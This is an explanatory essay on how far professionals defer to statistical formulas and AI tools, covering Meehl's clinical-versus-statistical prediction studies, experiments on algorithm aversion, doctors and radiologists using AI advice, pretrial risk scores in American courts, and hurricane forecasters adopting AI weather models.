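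Meehl's book, quoted in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, gives results for two prison psychiatrists who had judged the same kind of cases. When they predicted that a man would succeed on parole, they were right 85% and 80% of the time, against 76% for the tally. When they predicted failure, they were right 30% and 51% of the time, against 69%. They also set aside some men as doubtful, while the tally covered everyone. Recht uses a cutoff of ten favourable factors and reports that the tally was right 86% of the time for successes and 51% for failures. The two accounts disagree about where the tally did best, but both favour it.

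Other formulas give each factor a weight. To predict the grades of 162 new students at Minnesota, the psychologist Theodore Sarbin used an equation of the form

predicted grade = *a* + *b* × (rank in high school) + *c* × (aptitude test score),

with *a*, *b* and *c* estimated from earlier students. Five counsellors had the same two numbers, several more tests, an eight-page form that the student had filled in, and an interview. Among the women, the counsellors' predictions had a correlation of 0.69 with actual grades and the equation's had 0.70, where 1 would be a perfect match. Among the men, the figures were 0.35 and 0.45. All the additional information had gained the counsellors nothing.

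A formula can also use clinicians' impressions as inputs. A 1941 scale predicted how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy by combining 30 ratings, some of them highly speculative judgments about the patient's character. Its designer chose the weights by judgment. The scale was right for about 81% of 343 patients and the psychiatric staff for about 45%, calculated from the group figures that Grove and Meehl reproduce.

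By 1954 Meehl had found 16 to 20 studies, depending on how strictly he counted, that compared clinicians' predictions with statistical ones. In all but one, the statistical predictions were about as good as the clinicians' or better. He still thought it was too early to state a general law, because nearly all the studies were about predicting reoffending, recovery from psychosis or success in training.

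### What the meta-analysis found

Later researchers tested many more kinds of prediction. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled studies of health and behaviour and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. The 136 studies, which Grove and Meehl had summarised earlier, contained 617 comparisons and covered medical diagnosis, job performance, business failure and football results. The analysts counted one method as better in a study only if the gap was large enough to matter in practice, such as 60% of predictions correct against 50%.

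| Result | Studies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Formula clearly more accurate | 64 | 47% |
| About equal | 64 | 47% |
| Clinician clearly more accurate | 8 | 6% |

Judging by Recht's percentages, the full report moved one study from the first row to the second. The share of clear wins for the formula ranged from 33% to 47%, depending on the method of analysis, so a fair summary is that formulas are often better than clinicians and seldom worse.

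In most of the comparisons, the clinicians had all the information that went into the formula and more. No study gave the formula more information than the clinicians. Grove and Meehl looked for a field or profession in which clinicians did better and found none, as the eight studies that favoured clinicians had nothing obvious in common. Training and experience made little difference. In one experiment, judges learned immediately whether each of 861 judgments was right, but they were still much less accurate than an equation with four equally weighted variables.

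### Why formulas tend to win

Part of the explanation is that people apply their own rules inconsistently. The psychologist Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to judge from personality test profiles whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He then fitted an equation to each clinician's judgments, not to the patients' actual diagnoses. Each equation predicted the diagnoses better than the clinician whose judgments it was based on. It gave the test scores the same weights the clinician did, including the mistaken ones, but applied them the same way each time.

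Recht offers a more basic explanation, which is that the terms of the contest favour the formula "almost by definition". Suppose that 100 parolees have identical records and 30 of them will reoffend. A common way to score a forecast is to square the gap between the stated probability *p* and what happened (1 if the person reoffends, 0 if not), then average over everyone, so that lower scores are better. If a share *q* of the group reoffends and everyone gets the same forecast, the average is

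*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The second term doesn't depend on the forecast, so the best choice is *p* = *q*. Forecasting 30% for everyone gives a score of 0.21. A psychiatrist who forecasts 10% for half of the men and 50% for the others, but can't tell which men are riskier, gets 0.25. If the first half really do reoffend at 10% and the second at 50%, the score improves to 0.17. But then the psychiatrist must have noticed something that isn't in the record, and Meehl's rules allow the statistician to have that information too.

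Recht calls this "metrical determinism", because choosing the measure settles which procedure is best. This matters to the dispute over capability because a formula's superiority depends partly on someone's decision to judge by average accuracy on a recorded outcome. A doctor may also care about things nobody recorded. Still, the algebra doesn't explain all the evidence, because it assumes that people have equal information and that the statistician knows the true rates. In most of the studies, the clinicians knew more and many of the formulas had crude weights, yet the clinicians rarely did better.

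### The broken leg

Meehl himself supplied the best-known objection to relying on formulas. In his example, a formula gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday, but a colleague then learns that the professor has just broken his leg and is in a hip cast. Nobody would stick with 84%. The broken leg is decisive, but too rare for anyone to have included it in the formula. Patients' lives might contain many such facts, each rare, that only an attentive clinician would notice.

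Grove and Meehl answer that, for yes-or-no predictions, a clinician who sometimes overrides a formula is more accurate than the formula only if more than half of the overrides are correct. When the clinician and the formula agree, they are right or wrong together, and when they disagree, exactly one of them is right. Suppose a formula is right in 70 cases out of 100, and a clinician overrides it in 20 and is right in 8 of those. People tend to remember the 8 correct overrides, but the other 12 replaced correct predictions with wrong ones, so the clinician is right in only 66 cases.

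If spotting broken legs were a common clinical skill, clinicians should have won many of the 136 studies, but they won eight. Grove and Meehl conclude that such overrides tend to be wrong. That goes a little too far, because in the half of the studies that ended roughly level, clinicians' departures from the formula must have been right about as often as wrong. As Grove and Meehl concede, many disagreements also involve no special fact, and the clinician may just be weighing the ordinary facts badly that day. A few excellent overrides could be hidden among many poor ones, and in 1996 they knew of no study that had separated the two.

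They suggest that clinicians keep the right to override but set a high threshold for using it. The broken leg is persuasive because anyone can verify the cast and everyone agrees about its effect, neither of which is true of a feeling that a prisoner has changed. An early study by Melton shows how overriding a formula can go wrong. Fourteen counsellors predicted the grades of 543 students, and those who knew the statistical prediction tended to do worse than if they had copied it, although the difference was only borderline significant. The weakest counsellors improved when they used the statistical table.

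### Why clinicians went on deciding

Some of the reasons concern control over professional work. Grove and Meehl imagine telling 20 social workers who write reports for judges that two of them, supervised by a statistician, could do the job equally well. Even professionals whose jobs are safe may not want to learn that a clerk can match their most prestigious skill. Meehl once estimated that a case conference at a veterans' hospital cost at least 12 times as much as having a clerk apply a formula, but the people who attended the conference were the ones who would have had to abolish it. This fits Porter's claim that secure professions resist calculation until outsiders force it on them.

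Legal liability can have a similar effect. In *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Price, Gerke and Cohen explain that American courts generally judge doctors by the standard of care in their profession. A doctor who harms a patient by following unusual advice from an algorithm may be liable, while one who ignores good advice and gives the usual treatment is probably safe. This gives doctors a reason to use algorithms mainly to confirm what they would have done anyway. If using the algorithm became the standard of care, the same law would instead give them a reason to follow its advice.

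Practical difficulties also mattered. Many clinics had no formula for the decision they faced, and a formula needs a value for every item, but patients' records are often incomplete. Recht says that statisticians still have no especially good ways to handle missing data, and that formulas lose accuracy as populations change. Grove and Meehl argue, however, that a clinician's experience also goes out of date, and that a clerk could check a formula by tallying its hits and misses.

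They think poor education was probably the biggest cause. Many clinicians had never heard that anyone had compared the two methods, so their indifference is weak evidence against capability. This also means that professional training, which somebody designs and accredits, helped keep the formulas from gaining authority.

Life insurers, by contrast, have a doctor examine the applicant but follow the statistics when a strong statistical finding conflicts with the doctor's recommendation, Grove and Meehl write. Hospitals also employ doctors and can use statistical tables, but insurers lose money on bad predictions, and their managers have made the tables decisive. Formulas have gained authority in hospitals too when a professional body has written them into its rules. In 2013, for example, American heart guidelines tied advice on statins to a risk equation. Recht notes that medical risk scores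 can stay unchanged for decades even though they become ineffective within years, so rules can also preserve a formula's authority after it stops being accurate.

### Experiments on taking advice

All these influences operate together in a hospital, but in a laboratory researchers can change only what people know about an algorithm. In *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), participants chose between a human forecaster and a statistical algorithm. Those who had seen the algorithm perform were less willing to choose it, even when they had watched it do better than the human. Dietvorst and colleagues argue that this happens because people lose confidence faster in an algorithm than in a person who makes the same mistake.

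This fits poorly with Harari's account, in which people learn from experience that algorithms give better advice and so come to rely on them. Experience also shows people the algorithms' errors, and any formula that predicts human behaviour will make many. People who use a method that is right 70% of the time still see it fail in three cases out of ten, even if the alternative is right only 60% of the time.

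Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found something close to the opposite in *Algorithm Appreciation*. They gave people identical numerical advice and told some that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. To measure how far each person moved towards it, they used the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate).

The weight of advice measures how far people move toward advice they receive, from 0 if they ignore it to 1 if they adopt it completely. If a doctor puts a patient's risk of relapse at 30%, receives advice of 60% and settles on 42%, the doctor has moved 12 points out of a possible 30, so the weight of advice is 0.4. In one experiment, participants guessed from a photograph how heavy a stranger was. The average weight of advice was about 0.45 when they thought the advice came from an algorithm and 0.30 when they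 thought it came from other people.

Weight of advice measures how much an estimate shifts toward the advice, which may not change the decision. If the hospital admits patients whose risk is above 50%, the doctor in the example still sends the patient home despite a large shift in the estimate. If the first estimate had been 48%, a much smaller shift would have changed the decision.

The two sets of results can be reconciled, because Logg and colleagues' participants mostly hadn't seen the algorithm fail, while the aversion that Dietvorst and colleagues describe is strongest after people have. In the 2019 experiments, the preference for the algorithm also weakened when people were choosing between its estimate and their own. Professionals who made forecasts for a living gave its advice less weight than laypeople did, which made them less accurate. Like those professionals, a clinician facing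 a formula usually has a professional judgment of their own to defend, and also remembers cases in which the formula was wrong.

The main result of *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2020) is that people become more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. An organisation could thus increase an algorithm's authority in practice, without making it more accurate, by giving staff a small right to override it. In Melton's study, though, counsellors who adjusted the statistical prediction tended to make it worse, so allowing overrides may make predictions less accurate.

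These experiments are good evidence that a track record, a label or a right to make changes can alter how much people defer when no employer or law intervenes. They can't show how large the effect would be in a clinic, because a participant who picks the wrong forecaster might lose a small payment but isn't responsible for a patient and can't lose a medical licence. Those pressures could push either way. A doctor who fears a lawsuit might ignore a formula that colleagues don't use, and follow a bad one that they all use. The survey of firms cited in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* is closer to real working conditions. Many of the 240 firms did not use algorithms for forecasting, and those that did made fewer errors. The algorithms may not be the reason, though, since better-run firms might both forecast well and buy forecasting software.

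Surveys about imagined decisions, such as Milella and Cabitza's in *Perceiving AI as an Epistemic Authority or Algority*, provide less direct evidence. Between late 2022 and early 2024, their respondents, more than 60% of whom were under 26, answered questions about routes, dates, loans and criminal judgments. General trust in automation predicted deference slightly better than belief in good performance, which the questionnaire measured with statements such as "Automated systems rarely make mistakes". The strongest of the survey's weak correlations was between trust and accepting the replacement of experts, but the difference in acceptance between higher-trust and lower-trust groups was unclear (*p* = 0.09). People more attached to traditional authority were slightly less likely to prefer AI in criminal judgments (−0.11). Milella and Cabitza consider the practical implications minimal. The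 survey didn't show respondents a system succeeding or failing, so it can't show how people respond to capability itself.

### Doctors with AI advice

Studies of doctors using AI have found both too little deference and too much. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh and colleagues gave 50 American doctors difficult written cases. Doctors who could consult GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those who had only the usual reference sources. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. Much as in Melton's study, people with access to a better source of answers missed most of the benefit. However, the researchers wrote the prompts when GPT-4 worked alone, while the doctors had to work out for themselves how to use it.

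Radiologists showed the reverse problem in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023). Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from AI, some of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The least experienced gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. The radiologists may have behaved differently from Goh and colleagues' doctors because they received a definite answer for every image, whereas the doctors had to ask for one and interpret it. If so, how a hospital presents advice may matter as much as the quality of the advice.

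In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the MASAI trial of about 106,000 women, software scored the images of half of them, and the score determined whether one radiologist or two would read each mammogram. Radiologists still decided whom to call back. Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025 that this arrangement reduced readings by 44% and detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual procedure. The trial's protocol gave the software authority over radiologists' time, and the trial's results then gave other programmes a reason to adopt the same rule.

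Such a system may be harder to withdraw once doctors have worked with it, because their own skills may decline. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload might explain part of the fall. If the doctors did lose skill, the AI's advantage over them grew without any improvement in the software.

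## American judges and pretrial risk scores

Soon after an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home until the trial. The judge may demand money bail, and defendants who can't raise it stay in jail although no court has convicted them. The decision depends largely on a prediction about whether the defendant will miss a court date or commit another crime, so it resembles the parole decisions that Burgess studied in Illinois. Hospitals mostly left doctors free to ignore formulas, but several state legislatures have told judges how to use risk scores. In Kentucky, those instructions changed while the formula stayed the same. In Wisconsin and Utah, researchers randomly chose the cases in which judges would see a score.

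### How a score is built

Kentucky has scored defendants since 1976. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reproduces the version that courts used from March 2011 until mid-2013, a checklist of 12 questions worth up to 24 points. Up to 5 points counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 or more as high. Suppose the police arrest a woman who is already awaiting trial in another case, which adds 7 points. She has a misdemeanour conviction (2) and a history of drug abuse (2), and the court officer who interviews her can't verify a local address (2) or a means of support (1). Her 14 points make her high risk, but a payslip could verify her means of support and lower her score to 13, which is moderate. The officer then phones a judge, who hears the risk level but not the points and decides within a few minutes.

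The philanthropic foundation Arnold Ventures paid researchers to develop the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which needs no interview. It uses the defendant's age and eight facts about criminal history to score the risks of missing court and of new crime, each from 1 to 6, and to give a yes-or-no warning of violent crime. Its developers collected over 1.5 million case records, and *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) reports that they estimated the points for each factor from a set of 750,000. According to *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), they seem to have used logistic regression, which estimates how much each factor multiplies the odds of an outcome such as missing court, and then rounded the results to whole numbers to make scoring easier. Each jurisdiction adds its own rules for turning the scores into a recommendation, so defendants with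 identical records can get different recommendations in different states.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial tools, including the PSA, that found areas under the curve (AUCs) of 0.64 to 0.73. The AUC is the chance that a tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen defendant who went on to offend than to a randomly chosen one who didn't, with ties counting as half. Guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect tool 1.

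The percentage of correct predictions can be misleading. If only 5% of defendants reoffend, a tool that predicts that nobody will is right 95% of the time but useless. The AUC avoids this problem, but it measures only how well a tool ranks people by risk. A tool could have a good AUC and still overstate everyone's risk, and few validation studies check for that. The AUC also doesn't help a court decide how much risk to accept.

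### Three stages in Kentucky

For 35 years Kentucky's judges could use or ignore the risk score, and Stevenson and Doleac (2018) write that courts used it inconsistently. In spring 2011 the score put 90% of cases at low or moderate risk, according to McKay, but judges released only 32% of those defendants without money bail.

The legislature wanted to reduce the jail population and its cost. House Bill 463, which took effect in June 2011, required judges to consider the score and made release without money bail the default for defendants at low or moderate risk. Judges could still set bail if they gave a reason, but Albright notes that a word or two to the officer on the phone, such as "flight risk", was enough.

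At first, judges changed their orders considerably. Megan Stevenson, an economist and legal scholar, tracked the results in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018). Within months, the share of defendants released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points (reported from her study by The Intercept, 2020), and by more among those at low or moderate risk. But the share released at all, with or without paying, rose much less. Among low- and moderate-risk defendants, it rose from 63% to 67%, while full compliance would have raised it to 100%. Part of the difference between the two increases probably comes from defendants who would otherwise have paid bail.

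Stevenson and Doleac write that within a couple of years the release rate had fallen below its level before the law, and that by early 2016 more than half of the rise in release without bail had also disappeared. The median judge granted release without bail to 37% of low- and moderate-risk defendants, overruling the default about two-thirds of the time. Some judges granted it to more than 70% of these defendants and others to almost none.

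The default stayed in the statute throughout, so its wording can't explain both the rise and the fall. Esthappan (2024), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, links the decline in Stevenson's results to fading bureaucratic support for the tool. Judges may also have lost confidence in the tool after seeing some of the people they released commit crimes, as participants in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments lost confidence in an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. Release rates alone can't show which explanation is right. Either way, a default that judges can set aside with two words seems to need someone to keep promoting it.

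In July 2013 Kentucky replaced its checklist with the PSA, which was built on much more data. Stevenson found that the new tool had only a small effect on judges' decisions. This was the closest Kentucky came to changing the formula without changing the rule, but the result is only weak evidence against the view that authority comes from capability. Pretrial tools differ little in accuracy, and a judge who spends a few minutes on each case and rarely hears how it turned out would hardly notice a modest improvement.

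### The same score with a new default

House Bill 463 made the score compulsory and added the default, but it also required police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences, which changed the mix of people who came before judges. A comparison of release rates before and after the law therefore reflects the combined effects of several changes.

Albright isolates the effect of the default recommendation by comparing low- and moderate-risk defendants with high-risk defendants, for whom the law gave judges no recommendation. She used about 131,000 first bail decisions from 18 March 2011 to 30 June 2013, when the formula did not change, and left out the offences for which police were supposed to stop making arrests. Relative to the high-risk group, release without money bail rose by 15 percentage points for low- and moderate-risk defendants, from a starting rate of 31%.

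That estimate may still include judges who used to ignore the score and now had to hear it. To account for them, Albright compared outcomes at the scale's two cut-offs. Between 5 and 6 points, the label changes from low to moderate, but the recommendation stays the same. Between 13 and 14 points, the label changes from moderate to high, and after June 2011 the recommendation for release also ends there.

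At the lower cut-off, falling on the low-risk side raised a defendant's chance of release without bail by 7.9 percentage points before the law and 9.9 afterwards. If the label has the same effect whenever judges hear it, they were already hearing it in about 80% of cases before the law (7.9 ÷ 9.9). At the upper cut-off, the effect of falling on the lower-risk side rose by 6.2 points, from 6.5 to 12.7. Albright attributes at least 4.6 of those 6.2 points to the recommendation, after allowing for the 20% of cases where the label was also new. Judges released without bail only 16% of defendants with 14 points, so the recommendation raised such releases near the cut-off by 30% to 40%.

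She also looked at people facing misdemeanour charges who had no risk factors. Judges learned nothing new from being told that these defendants were low risk, but the share released without bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

Albright explains this through blame. In her model, a judge sets money bail when

*P*(misconduct if released) × cost of misconduct > *P*(jail if bail is set) × cost of jailing,

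where both costs are damage to the judge's own reputation. Suppose a defendant has a 10% chance of misconduct, bail would keep her in jail half the time, and the judge expects a release that goes wrong to cost ten times as much as jailing someone. The left side is 0.1 × 10 = 1 and the right side is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, so the judge sets bail. If the judge can point to the legislature's recommendation, the cost of a bad release might fall from 10 to 4. The left side is then 0.4, and the defendant goes home. Her predicted risk has not changed.

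This is unusually good evidence that governance has an effect of its own, because the formula was equally accurate before and after the law. But the effect was limited. Among defendants with 13 points, release without bail rose by about 10 percentage points from 18%, so judges still set money bail for most of them. Albright's data also begin less than three months before the law took effect, after the legislature had passed it, so some judges may already have begun to adjust. The 80% figure depends on a small and uncertain difference between two estimates. It also seems to conflict with accounts of judges disregarding the tool, although a judge can consider a score without acting on it.

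The legislature also decided how lenient the recommendation would be, because the formula ranks defendants but doesn't set the score below which release is recommended. Albright calculates that a cut-off matching judges' existing practice would have recommended release only for defendants scoring below 4 points, while the legislature chose 14. The legislature could have used the same formula, with the same accuracy, in a rule that increased the use of bail.

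Older sentencing guidelines offer another comparison. As Albright recounts, Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012) studied cases in which officials had made arithmetic mistakes in calculating the recommended sentence, and judges' sentences moved with the mistaken recommendations. The study shows that a recommendation can change a sentence even when it is incorrect. It doesn't show that judges would have followed advice they thought was wrong, because they presumably didn't know about the errors.

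### What better predictions could do

The strongest evidence that algorithms can make better bail decisions than judges comes from a simulation. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues trained a machine-learning model on New York City arrests. They estimated that letting the model decide could reduce the number of people in jail by 42% with no increase in crime, or reduce crime by up to 25% while jailing as many people as before.

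The researchers first had to deal with not knowing what jailed defendants would have done if released. Courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges are more lenient than others. Suppose that lenient judges release 90 defendants in 100 and strict judges release 80. The researchers can take the lenient judges' 90, whose later behaviour is on record, and remove the 10 that the model rates riskiest, as if they had been jailed. They then compare the crimes of the remaining 80 with those of the 80 whom strict judges released. If the model's 80 commit fewer crimes, its selection was better than the strict judges' at the same release rate.

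Kleinberg and colleagues also trained a model to predict the judges' decisions instead of the defendants' behaviour, and concluded that judges often treat noise as signal. This resembles Goldberg's finding that clinicians apply their own rules inconsistently. Judges see the defendant's manner and hear details of the arrest that are not in the data, and some of this information apparently makes their predictions worse.

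These projections differ from Kentucky's results for several reasons. In the simulation, the model's choice always takes effect, whereas Kentucky's judges could and did overrule the default. Kleinberg and colleagues also used a method that builds many decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it, while courts mostly use short checklists. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one advanced machine-learning system in use, at Pennsylvania's parole board. They suggest that courts may avoid such systems partly because the models are hard to understand. Simulations comparing these models with older methods have also had mixed results, perhaps because a court file contains only a few simple facts for a complicated model to use.

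New York's simulation suggests that a more capable system than most courts use was possible by 2018, and that its accuracy alone did not get it into courtrooms. It doesn't show that judges elsewhere who ignored a checklist were rejecting better decisions than their own.

### Two trials of the same tool

Randomised trials avoid the problems of comparing years or states. The Wisconsin trial that Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed covered 1,891 first hearings in Dane County. The judge saw the PSA only in randomly chosen cases. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a larger trial of the same tool, with 9,855 cases in four Utah counties. The Utah judges made their first decision from a file containing the charges and a paragraph or two by the arresting officer, without a hearing or any argument from lawyers.

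The table gives shares of all cases in each group. "Release" means release without cash bail, and the second and third rows show the disagreements.

| Recommendation and decision | Dane County, PSA hidden | Dane County, PSA shown | Utah, PSA hidden | Utah, PSA shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release recommended, judge released | 54.1% | 57.3% | 13.3% | 18.0% |
| Release recommended, judge set cash bail | 9.4% | 7.4% | 52.7% | 46.1% |
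| Release not recommended, judge released | 20.7% | 17.1% | 5.0% | 5.6% |
| Release not recommended, judge set cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% | 29.0% | 30.3% |

In Dane County, the judge's decisions matched the PSA's recommendation about 70% of the time when the judge had not seen it. In Utah, the figure was only 42%, because judges set cash bail in about four-fifths of cases while the tool recommended release in about two-thirds. Showing the PSA raised agreement by similar amounts, 5.6 percentage points in Dane County and 6.0 in Utah. These increases set a minimum for the tool's influence and suggest that it was modest in both places, though the agreement rates alone could give the impression that the tool had far more authority in Dane County.

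In Dane County, the judge moved towards the PSA whether it was more lenient or harsher than the judge would otherwise have been. These shifts nearly cancelled out, so the share of defendants facing cash bail stayed at about 25%. In Utah, almost all the change was towards leniency. When the PSA recommended release, judges granted it in about 28% of cases if they saw the recommendation and 20% if they didn't. When it did not recommend release, seeing it made almost no difference. That fits Albright's idea that a recommendation protects a judge who takes the lenient option, but Utah's judges were already so strict that they had little room to become stricter.

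Ben-Michael and colleagues also tested whether the PSA helped the judge make fewer mistakes. They defined a mistake as setting cash bail for someone who would not have missed court or committed a crime if released, or releasing someone who would. The PSA did not significantly change the rate of mistakes. Following its recommendations alone would have led to more mistakes than the judge made about who would miss court and who would commit a violent crime, mainly because it recommended cash bail for people who didn't need it. A large language model available in 2024 also did worse than the judge.

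The Dane County result makes it hard to attribute the PSA's low influence to one cause. The judge was free to ignore the PSA because it was only advice, but on this measure the judge was also right to rely on it sparingly. Both findings are consistent with the view that authority follows capability. Kentucky is much harder to explain on that view, because the law there changed how much judges deferred to a tool whose accuracy stayed the same.

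### Elections and offices

Judges rarely face consequences for jailing a harmless person, because nobody learns what that person would have done if released, but if someone they release commits a serious crime, the case may be in the news before the next election. Stevenson and Doleac argue that this gives judges a reason to resist lenient recommendations, no matter how accurate they are. Kentucky's trial judges are elected, and Virginia's depend on the legislature for reappointment. New Jersey's judges were appointed by governors who supported the state's bail reform, which introduced the PSA and nearly ended money bail, and the jail population fell sharply. This comparison suggests that how judges are selected may affect whether they follow the scores, but nearly ending money bail might have reduced New Jersey's jail population with a different score or with none.

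Elections also allow a closer test, because their timing is unrelated to a formula's accuracy. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* reports that judges who faced re-election in competitive partisan contests became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct by defendants hardly changed, so the judges do not seem to have been using the tool more skilfully. The tool had more authority over them for a few weeks because ignoring it had become politically riskier.

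Virginia's experience with sentencing was similar to Kentucky's with bail. After a reform lengthened sentences, the legislature asked for a tool to identify the 25% of nonviolent offenders with the lowest risk, so that judges could give them probation or shorter terms. The state adopted it statewide in 2002 for drug, larceny and fraud cases. If judges had always followed the tool, they would have used these alternatives up to a quarter more often. But the share of eligible offenders who received them fell from 34% to 33%. The median judge gave an alternative sentence to about 40% of the people the tool recommended for one, the strictest to around 20% and the most lenient to almost 70%. These judges had the same tool and the same law, so much of the variation must come from their own views, their caseloads or the alternatives available locally.

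### Tools that judges ignore or use selectively

Pennsylvania's legislature ordered the creation of a risk assessment tool for sentencing in 2010, and courts began using it ten years later. For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 15 judges and eight probation officers and officials, and found that most judges ignored the tool. Some called it "useless" or "a non-thing". Even strong supporters of risk assessment criticised it, which suggests that judges had reasons for ignoring it beyond the distrust of algorithms or fear of losing control that researchers often cite.

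Pruss gives three organisational reasons instead. First, the tool flags when judges should seek more information, usually a background report on the offender, but counties had very different habits about ordering these reports, and many judges kept to their county's habits. Second, the state's sentencing commission had responded to years of public criticism by removing one controversial feature after another. Early versions gave judges a detailed picture of an offender's risk, while the final one shows the words "Additional Information" for both low- and high-risk offenders and "NA" for everyone else. Third, the commission had trouble getting information about the tool to judges.

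A judge who sees only those words can't tell whether the formula rated someone as safe or dangerous, so the judge would have no grounds to trust the formula even if it were accurate. The legislature had mandated the tool but hadn't required anyone to act on it. The commission's early analysis found no effect on sentencing, which supports the interviews. Only 17% of the judges Pruss approached took part, but she thinks they were probably more familiar with such tools than most, so judges in general may have paid even less attention to this one.

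Judges in some other courts have used the authority of risk scores to strengthen their own. Esthappan interviewed 27 judges in four large urban courts between July 2022 and July 2023, 44% of those who handled pretrial hearings there. The judges selectively cited the scores to justify punitive decisions. This helped them get through heavy caseloads and defend their decisions against public criticism and the legal requirement to use the least restrictive conditions.

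Such cases look like deference in court records, although the judge may have decided before mentioning the score. Esthappan also cites a national survey by DeMichele and colleagues (2019) in which 79% of judges said they always or often decided in line with a tool's recommendations, far above the median judge's rate in Kentucky. The two groups of judges differ, and judges can easily agree with a tool that recommends what they already want. They may also remember the cases where they agreed with the tool better than those where they didn't.

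Judges who follow a risk score selectively can make outcomes less fair than the formula alone would. Pruss cites research finding that Kentucky's judges overrode lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants, which widened the racial gap in release. In Virginia, judges sentenced Black defendants more harshly than others with the same score. But Virginia's formula counted youth as a risk, and would have lengthened young people's sentences if judges had followed it. Judges regularly departed from it, which prevented some of that increase.

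### When judges are right to override

Judges who override a score may have relevant information that the score doesn't include. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang examined this possibility in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), using bail cases from a large mid-Atlantic city. Judges responded to the tool, and release rates fell sharply where its recommendation changed from release to detention. But they often overrode it, for defendants with low scores as well as high ones. The researchers compared misconduct among the defendants each judge released with the misconduct that would have occurred if the algorithm had chosen whom to release at the same release rate.

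About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random choices. The other 10% did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness. These judges seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked. They also overreacted less to dramatic events, such as another released defendant's arrest for a violent crime. Grove and Meehl lacked a study that separates excellent overrides from poor ones. Angelova and colleagues come close to providing one, but they separate judges rather than individual decisions.

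The Dane County trial adds an example of a judge overriding a risk score with good results. By Grove and Meehl's arithmetic, a person who makes fewer mistakes than a formula on yes-or-no predictions must have been right in more than half of the cases where the two disagreed. This judge may have belonged to the skilled minority, or the PSA may have suited Dane County badly, and evidence from one county isn't enough to tell which.

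These findings weaken the case for binding every judge to a score, because that would prevent the good overrides. They don't support unlimited discretion either, because that would allow the bad ones, which in the mid-Atlantic city came from nine judges in ten. A court could instead give more discretion to judges whose overrides have turned out well. It would have to keep records of each judge's results over many cases, and elected judges might object to being compared.

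Imai and colleagues give another reason to override even a correct prediction. A risk score estimates what a defendant will do if released without bail, but a judge needs to know whether bail would change it. Some defendants would stay out of trouble either way, and others would offend either way. Bail might prevent some people from offending but push others into crime, perhaps because they lose their jobs. A defendant who would offend either way could have the same high score as one whom bail would stop, although bail would help only with the latter. In the Utah cases where judges saw the PSA, 11.8% of defendants released on its advice faced a new arrest or citation within two years, compared with 14.8% of those given cash bail against its advice. The judges may have spotted riskier people whom the tool had missed, or the bail itself may have done harm. The raw figures fit both explanations,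 and a judge couldn't learn which was true from a more accurate risk score.

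## Hurricane forecasters and AI weather models

The US National Hurricane Center (NHC) forecasts hurricanes and weaker tropical storms in the Atlantic and eastern Pacific. Every six hours during a storm, its forecasters issue an official prediction of the storm's position and wind strength at intervals over the next five days. They consult many computer models as decision support and choose how much weight to give each. In *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (The Straits Times, 2026), NHC operations chief Dan Brown says that forecasters began using AI models in late June 2025 and names Google DeepMind's model among the best performers. The forecasters took up an accurate model within a season or two, whereas clinicians mostly ignored accurate formulas for decades.

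### How an AI weather model learns

A traditional weather model starts from the current state of the atmosphere and solves equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture, which takes a supercomputer hours. An AI model also starts from the current state but estimates what comes next from patterns in past weather. According to the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, most of these models learn from reanalyses, which are reconstructions of the global atmosphere based on decades of observations.

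Developers train the model by giving it the state of the atmosphere at one past moment and having it predict the state some hours later. A training program compares the prediction with the reanalysis, adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the error, and repeats this across the whole record. To make a forecast, the model predicts the next state from the current one, then uses that prediction to predict the state after it, and so on.

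According to Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026), the company trained its cyclone model on nearly 20 terabytes of atmospheric data and on IBTrACS, an archive of almost 5,000 past storms. The model produces a 15-day forecast in under a minute, so DeepMind can run it many times with small variations. The model made 50 forecasts at a time in 2025 and 1,000 in 2026. The average of these forecasts gives a best estimate, and their spread indicates how uncertain that estimate is.

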